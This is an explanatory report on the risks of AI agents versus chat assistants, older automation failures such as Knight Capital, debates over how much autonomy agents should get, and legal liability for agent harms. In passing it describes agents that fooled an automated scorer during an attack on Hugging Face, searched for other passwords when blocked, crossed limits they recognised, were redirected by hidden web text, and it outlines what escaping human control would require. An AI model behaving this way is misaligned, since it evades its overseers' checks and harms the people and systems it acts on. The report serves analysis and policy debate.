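False information also spreads mainly through people who read an answer and believe it. Of the 224 incidents in which users could not tell where information came from, 184 involved systems with low autonomy. A chat assistant can also persuade people to choose sponsored books without having access to their accounts. An agent can work at a larger scale because it can open accounts, send messages and adjust a campaign by itself.

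Dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a chemical weapon, can do harm once a person has it. Agents are harder to test for this risk than chat assistants. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes tests that place a model partway through a harmful task and check whether it makes the next tool call. The developers left chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of these tests because realistic simulations were too difficult to build.

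| | Chat assistant | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act before harm occurs | Usually the user or a reader, unless the conversation itself does the harm | Often nobody, once the user has set the task |
| Speed | As fast as a person acts on an answer, while dependence can take months | Seconds for a deletion or payment |
| Reversibility | People can correct a false statement if they learn of it, but not every decision based on it | Depends on backups, undo periods and whether data has reached outsiders |
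| Exposure to attack | Low if it reads only what the user types | Higher, because it reads outside material and can act on it |
| Effect on third parties | Mostly through what the user does with the answer | Direct, through messages, purchases and changes to shared systems |

The first row explains much of the difference. Suppose a model proposes a destructive command in one task in 1,000. If chat users run one in five of these commands, one task in 5,000 ends in damage. An agent that runs its commands without review does damage five times as often with the same model. The advantage of chat disappears if users paste in commands without reading them.

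Many products now combine chat and agent functions. The EchoLeak attack worked on an assistant whose user had only asked a question, because the assistant could read private files and incoming mail. Agents also usually talk to their users, so they can cause most of the harms of a chat assistant in addition to those specific to agents.

### Knight Capital and older automation

On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, or roughly $10 million a minute. Its software followed fixed rules and involved no language model. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, explained the causes in an order in October 2013:

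1. Knight installed new code on the servers that sent customers' orders to the stock market. A technician missed one of the eight servers.
2. The new code reused a signal that had once switched on an old function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed.
3. When trading opened, the eighth server responded to the signal by running the old function. This no longer registered when an order was complete, so it kept sending more.
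4. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.
5. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers. Those servers then started running the old function too.

Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, but the firm had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Knight also had no control that would stop trading once its total exposure passed a limit.

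Several risks of AI agents are therefore older than language models. Knight's software acted faster than people could understand the problem, had permission to spend far more than its task required, and gave warnings that nobody used. A hard limit on total spending would have contained the loss, as a spending cap would for a similar mistake by an agent. How much a system is allowed to do can matter more than how capable it is. Knight lost about a thousand times as much as the agent that sent $441,000 in cryptocurrency by mistake.

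People also stopped supervising reliable machines long before coding agents existed. The taxonomy includes the case of a Tesla driver who died in 2016 when his car went under a lorry while using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of his last journey, and his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time despite 13 warnings. Wang and colleagues link this to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which argued that people become less prepared to take over as a system performs better.

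Other risks are new, or at least much larger. An agent that meets an obstacle can search a company's files for another password, and a sentence hidden on a web page can redirect it. Neither could have happened with Knight's software, whose task was narrow enough for engineers to list in advance the actions it should take. An agent that accepts requests in ordinary language can face situations that neither its developer nor its user has considered. This flexibility can also help, since an agent may stop and ask about an instruction that makes no sense, whereas Knight's server continued until people shut it down.

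### Dangers that need more capable systems

The most serious warnings about AI concern systems with general human-level ability or beyond, which might escape human control permanently. Such an escape would require things that today's agents have not shown:

- The system would have to keep running while its developer, cloud providers and governments tried to shut it down. METR judged this well beyond the abilities that agents had shown by early 2026.
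- It would have to hide its plans from human investigators for a long time. The agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to fool an automated scorer but very rarely considered hiding from people.
- It would have to pursue a goal that outlasts its task. A harness can store a model's plans, but the agents in the attack mostly worked on problems connected with their test.

The second and third might change with different training or a different harness, without much increase in ability. The first seems to depend more on ability, and also on how well people defend their computers.

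Incidents of overreach by today's agents show that an agent can recognise a limit and still cross it, and that many agents can coordinate without being told to. They are weaker evidence about what a far more capable system would do. Permissive environments contributed to nearly all the incidents that Bouke reviewed, so better isolation could have prevented much of the harm. A more capable agent might escape isolation that would stop today's agents, but these incidents cannot show how much more capable it would need to be.

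Current tests are also a poor guide to how agents behave over longer runs. Suppose that on each attempt at a task, one agent has a 1 per cent chance of completing it properly and a 1 per cent chance of breaking its limits, while for a second agent both chances are 10 per cent. In Bouke's model, a test that allows ten attempts would find violations in 9 per cent of the first agent's runs and 45 per cent of the second's. With unlimited attempts, both figures would be 50 per cent. The first agent looks much safer only because the test ends early. None of the 102 evaluations that Bouke reviewed published all the information needed to correct for this.

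According to Bouke, the United Nations scientific panel that called the Hugging Face attack an early warning also asked for incident reporting like that in aviation and medicine. Such reporting is sensible whether or not the attack foreshadows something worse, because it would also help companies prevent ordinary accidents.

### How much independence should developers allow?

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that developers should stop at semi-autonomous agents. They worked at Hugging Face and wrote the paper more than a year before agents attacked the company. Their five-level scale runs from a model whose output has no effect on what a program does next to one that writes and runs new code. They call a system "fully autonomous" if it can write and run new code beyond limits set in advance.

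Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research and product descriptions, listed the values that agents are supposed to serve, and examined how giving up control to agents affects each one. Some effects are mixed. Greater autonomy makes an agent more helpful, for example, but can encourage people to rely on it too much. Other effects are mostly harmful. An error that would produce one wrong answer in a chat can affect every later step of a multi-step task. They are most concerned about safety, including loss of life, and conclude that semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of risks and benefits than fully autonomous ones.

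Their conclusion rests on a qualitative review, which cannot show how quickly risk rises with autonomy or whether the benefits might rise faster. Coding agents already write and run new code, so only the sandbox and their user's ability to stop them keep them semi-autonomous. If the user approves almost everything, as most of Anthropic's testers did, the user has little control in practice. The argument therefore supports enforceable limits more strongly than it supports relying on user approval.

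Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, and his colleagues go further in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), where they propose developing AI that is not an agent at all. Their "Scientist AI" would have one part that forms theories to explain data and another that uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts would indicate how uncertain their outputs are, and neither would have goals in the world. Bengio and colleagues argue that catastrophe requires both great ability and a goal, so removing the goal could make a highly capable AI safe to use.

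Such a system could also supervise agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm. Software would block the action if the estimate were too high. Coding agents already have similar automated checks, but this checker would not be built on a model trained to pursue tasks.

The main difficulty is keeping such a system from becoming an agent. Somebody could turn a very good question-answering system into one by writing a program that repeatedly asks it what to do next and carries out each answer. Companies have a reason to do this, because customers pay for finished work. A non-agentic system could also still give dangerous knowledge to a malicious user, so the proposal addresses the danger of an AI pursuing its own goals better than it addresses misuse.

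In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the economy because organisations adapt slowly. They reject the picture of AI as a potential superintelligence, and expect people to remain in control by using methods such as monitoring, audits, restricted permissions and automatic cut-offs, many of which already exist in other industries. They also argue that a model often lacks the context to tell whether a request is malicious, so much of the defence against misuse has to come from elsewhere, for example from email filters and software updates.

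GTG-1002 supports their point about context, since each small job looked legitimate on its own. Knight Capital and PocketOS fit their view of accidents, because known engineering methods would have limited both losses. But their confidence depends on companies using these methods. Many developers run coding agents with permission checks off, and OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alert showed that the agents were communicating. Slow adoption in hospitals and power stations may still give people time to learn from failures in less dangerous settings.

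The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped to write, is more cautious than any of these advocates. It concludes that agents pose greater risks because people have less opportunity to intervene before a failure does harm. It also judges that current systems lack the capabilities to cause a permanent loss of control, though they are improving in relevant areas. The attack on Hugging Face, which happened after the report was published in February 2026, strengthens the first conclusion. It gives little reason to abandon the second, since the agents stopped when outside processes and Hugging Face's defenders cut them off.

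Much of this disagreement is about whether ordinary security will keep up with more capable agents. Repeating the same containment test on each new generation of agents would help settle it. If well-isolated agents still fail to escape as their abilities grow, that would strengthen Narayanan and Kapoor's position, whereas escapes from environments that independent experts had checked and considered secure would greatly strengthen the case for limiting autonomy itself.

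## Who is liable when an agent causes harm?

Nobody can sue an AI agent, so its user, one of the companies behind it or the victim has to bear the loss. Courts have decided few cases about agents so far, and most of the rules they would apply are much older than the technology.

### The law of agency

The law of agency governs people who act for others, such as an estate agent or an employee who orders supplies. American courts often rely on the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which the American Law Institute published in 2006 as a summary of the law. Under the Restatement, agency begins when one person (the principal) agrees that another (the agent) will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents.

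An agent has actual authority to do what the principal asked and whatever else the agent reasonably believes the principal wants. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an assistant whose boss wants an urgent document delivered 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant pays FedEx $150, although other services cost $100 and $75. The boss set no price limit and stressed the urgency, so the assistant probably had authority to spend that much. Riedl and Desai explain in an earlier paper that if the boss had set a limit of $100, the assistant would have to pay the other $50.

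Apparent authority depends on what the principal has led an outsider to believe. A company that appoints a vice-president of operations may have to honour a large contract that person signs, even if it had privately forbidden the deal. An agent who exceeds their authority may also have to compensate an outsider who loses money as a result. Without such rules, principals could disown any deal that turned out badly, and few people would want to trade with agents.

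Agents also owe their principals a duty of loyalty, which means putting the principal's interests first. An agent who is given $10,000 to buy widgets and finds them for $9,000 may not keep the difference. The duty of care requires the competence that similar agents normally show, and an agent with special skills must meet a higher standard. Agents must pass on important facts and sometimes ask the principal to clarify an instruction.

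### When a principal answers for an agent

A principal has to honour a contract if the agent had actual or apparent authority to make it. Different rules apply to torts, which are civil wrongs such as carelessly damaging someone's property. A principal is liable for an agent's tort if the agent had actual authority for the act or the principal later approved it. The principal may also be liable for carelessness in choosing, training or supervising the agent, but only for foreseeable harm.

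Employers are liable more broadly, for torts that their employees commit within the scope of employment, even if the employer did nothing wrong. That scope depends on the job. *Agents Aren’t Agents*, a paper by Cheong and colleagues, notes that being drunk during working hours can fall within the scope of a sailor's employment but not a truck driver's.

### Why software does not fit

An AI agent is not a legal person. It cannot consent to act for anyone, own the money to pay compensation or lose a professional licence. It can also be hard to say who the legal principal and agent are, as three examples from Cheong and colleagues illustrate:

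- Someone asks ChatGPT to find cheap flights. This creates no agency relationship, because the search does not affect anyone else's legal position.
- Someone tells an airline's own AI agent to book a flight. The traveller is at best a third party to the airline's agent, even though the agent seems to be working for the traveller.
- An author hires a literary agency that uses AI agents to approach publishers. The agency may be the author's legal agent, and the software is its means of doing the work.

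Several companies usually shape an agent's behaviour, so each can blame another for a failure. Under agency law, a principal is less likely to be liable for a tort when the agent works independently. Kolt warns that applying that law directly to AI could encourage operators to avoid liability by not controlling their agents.

### One mistaken purchase

Suppose a customer asks a shopping agent to buy one office chair for no more than $200. The agent orders ten at $200 each. It then tries to cancel nine of them through the seller's online ordering system and overwrites the seller's stock records. The two losses are $1,800 for the unwanted chairs and $5,000 to restore the records.

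A human assistant who did this would have had no actual authority to buy the other nine chairs. The customer might still owe the seller for them if the customer's conduct had suggested that the assistant had authority, but could then recover the money from the assistant. The seller could sue the assistant over the records, and perhaps also the customer, as the assistant's employer or for careless supervision. Neither the customer nor the seller could recover money from an AI agent.

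Kolt uses agency law as a guide to new rules, and does not argue that courts should apply it directly to software. He suggests allocating liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. In the chair case, both criteria point mainly to the developer, which has the test results and can change the design. A customer who had ignored a clear warning might reasonably share the liability.

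Kolt also identifies two rules that may work badly for AI. If developers are liable only for foreseeable harm, this developer could argue that nobody expected a shopping agent to alter stock records. If specialised agents have to meet a higher standard of care, large companies such as OpenAI and Google may leave making them to smaller companies with less money to spend on safety.

Desai and Riedl regard AI agents as tools and treat agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve. Online commerce already deals with some of these problems. For example, a seller's system checks that the buyer can pay, and a bank can often reverse a payment when an agent has exceeded its authority. Reversing the payment would help the customer with the unwanted chairs, but it would not correct the stock records, and the seller would still have to get the chairs back.

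Riedl and Desai also want agents to disclose whom they represent. Some bots book restaurant tables and resell the reservations, and if nobody turns up, the restaurant may not know whom to ask for compensation. With disclosure, the chair seller would know which customer to contact, but not whether that customer should pay for the developer's mistake.

Cheong and colleagues think that comparing AI agents to human agents misleads users, who may assume that an AI agent owes them loyalty and will answer for its mistakes. They think the only plausible legal agent is the company providing the service, which would have to take full responsibility for what its software does. The company would then be liable for both the chairs and the records.

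Some scholars would treat the company as the agent's employer, which would limit the company's liability for unforeseeable acts. Cheong and colleagues reject the comparison because courts usually place an act outside an employee's job for reasons such as a personal motive, which software rarely has. They consider it more natural to treat every malfunction as part of the agent's work.

Cheong and colleagues also worry that companies will use approval prompts to shift blame. If the customer had clicked "approve" on the order for ten chairs, the company could present the mistake as the customer's decision. The concern is serious because people often approve actions without noticing the danger, as Anthropic found in its trial with professional testers.

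### Negligence and product liability

Neither the customer nor the seller needs agency law to sue the developer. In a negligence claim, they would have to prove that it failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their loss. American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the loss it would prevent, using a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if:

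B < P × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. If one order in 1,000 causes $5,000 of damage to a seller's records, P × L is $5 per order. A developer would look careless if it left out a check that would prevent the damage for $1 per order. The formula is only a guide, and a claimant would struggle to use it because developers publish little about how often their agents fail.

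A court hearing a negligence claim can also consider the other parties' conduct. The seller may have been careless if its ordering system let customers change stock records. The customer may have been careless in giving the agent an account with more access than a purchase required.

Product liability holds a manufacturer responsible for harm from a defective product, often without proof of carelessness. This would help the seller, who never dealt with the developer and does not know how it tested the agent. But American courts have not settled when software counts as a product, and they often refuse to compensate purely financial losses under this kind of claim, so the claim for the $1,800 would probably fail. The claim for the records would depend partly on whether the court regarded damaged data as damaged property.

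### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known decision about a company's responsibility for its AI concerns a chatbot. Jake Moffatt used Air Canada's website in 2022 to book flights after his grandmother died. The airline's chatbot told him he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after buying his ticket. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

Air Canada suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected that argument. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

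The decision does not bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. But the reasoning would apply at least as strongly to a business whose agent makes sales. It offers less guidance on the chair case, where another company built the agent and the agent acted for the customer.

Some businesses accept responsibility without a lawsuit. Desai and Riedl mention a company whose software quoted customers the wrong prices. Its chief executive honoured the quotes and kept testing the software to prevent further mistakes.

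### Amazon v. Perplexity

The leading American case on agents is about whether they may access a website. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Amazon alleged that Perplexity had disguised Comet as a human user to get past technical barriers. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competing product.

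In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney temporarily barred Perplexity's AI shopping assistant from Amazon's site. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned her order on 4 August. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* calls this the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms.

The CFAA required Amazon to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed Amazon's computers without authorisation or beyond what it was authorised to do (Smith, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, 2026). The outcome depended on how the assistant worked. According to *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026), it took screenshots of the user's browser, sent them to Perplexity's servers and received instructions for navigating the site. But the user's own browser sent the requests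 to Amazon, and Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly.

Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the law punishes "whoever" gains access, which the court took to mean a person. The court regarded the assistant as a tool, however advanced, so it concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers and that Perplexity probably had not.

Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) suggests that the decision may give developers some protection. The judges noted limits to that protection, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Vacates Injunction In Amazon Suit Against Perplexity* (2026). The court was deciding whether to keep a temporary ban in place, and it did not consider who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing or damages records. Its reasoning could also hurt users, because if the user is the one who enters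 a website, the website's owner may have more reason to pursue the user when something goes wrong.

The dispute continued after the August ruling:

- **10 September.** The Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon to keep the assistant off its site, as reported in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).
- **September.** Amazon filed an amended complaint. It accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*.
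- **20 November.** Perplexity asked the trial court to dismiss the amended case. The judge indicated that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's employees, might be viable, according to Eslinger (2026), in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*.
- **1 December.** The latest ruling was reported by Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*. The judge cut some of the claims but let those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed.

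Amazon still has to prove the remaining claims. The August decision relied on which computer contacted Amazon, so a version of the assistant that connects differently could lead to a different result.

### California's AB 316

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from using the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In the chair case, neither the developer nor the customer could defend a claim by arguing that the agent had acted by itself.

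AB 316 does not make anyone automatically liable. The seller would still have to prove a claim such as negligence. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the damage, that it was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly at fault.

### European law

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product. Member states must write it into national law, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A person who suffers harm must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove.

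The directive would probably not help with either loss in the chair case. It lets individuals claim compensation for death, injury, property damage and the loss of data they do not use professionally. An unwanted purchase is a purely financial loss, and the seller's stock records are business data. The directive would be more useful to someone whose agent destroyed family photographs because of a defect. National contract and negligence laws would still apply to the chairs and the records.

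The EU's AI Act, by contrast, sets safety and transparency duties but does not give victims a general right to compensation. Since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models to document their models and give information to companies that build products on them. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

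These duties apply to agents indirectly. If a shopping company builds an agent on another company's model, the model's developer must explain what the model can and cannot do. The shopping company is responsible for the agent as a finished system, and its duties depend largely on what the agent is used for. The strict rules for high-risk systems will usually apply to an agent that screens job applicants but not to one that buys chairs. A breach of these duties could help a victim prove negligence under national law, but the victim would still need a separate legal claim.

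### When the contract disclaims the loss

Software companies commonly state in their terms of service that they don't guarantee their products will work perfectly, and Desai and Riedl expect companies that offer AI agents to do the same. The terms can also cap the company's liability, require private arbitration or prevent customers from suing as a group.

Suppose the shopping agent's terms cap the developer's liability at the $240 the customer paid in fees over the past year. The customer has to pay $1,800 for the extra chairs, and a court orders the customer to pay the seller $5,000 for the records. The customer can recover at most $240 from the developer and has to cover the other $6,560.

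The seller never accepted the developer's terms, so the cap would not normally stop the seller from suing the developer directly. But suing the customer may be easier, because the seller knows who the customer is and its own terms may make account holders responsible for whatever happens through their accounts. If neither claim succeeds, the seller pays to restore the records.

American courts generally enforce terms that change an agent's duties if the principal has agreed to them. They may refuse to enforce terms that remove the basic duty of good faith, but Cheong and colleagues point out that this standard is vague and that challenging a term is expensive. In some professions, legislators have set duties that contracts cannot remove. California, for example, requires talent agents to hold a licence and bans them from splitting fees with employers. No comparable rules cover most of the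 work AI agents do, such as managing email. The EU directive prevents companies from excluding liability by contract, but only for the kinds of damage it covers.

### Finding out what went wrong

Even a good legal claim can fail for lack of evidence. Cheong and colleagues note that the same harmful action could result from poor testing, a risk the company knew about, or a deliberate attempt to avoid a worse harm. Outsiders cannot tell these apart without internal records, and the threat of lawsuits may lead some companies to discard their logs. Kolt discusses proposals for identifiers that show when an agent is involved and for logs of what it did. Such records would help the chair seller show whether the customer's instructions or the developer's software caused the damage.

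Official investigators, like those in the Knight Capital case, can sometimes get evidence that private claimants cannot. Australia's investigation into the OpenAI agent that accessed the country's health portals may also produce such evidence, but opening an investigation does not establish that the access was unlawful or who would be liable for it.
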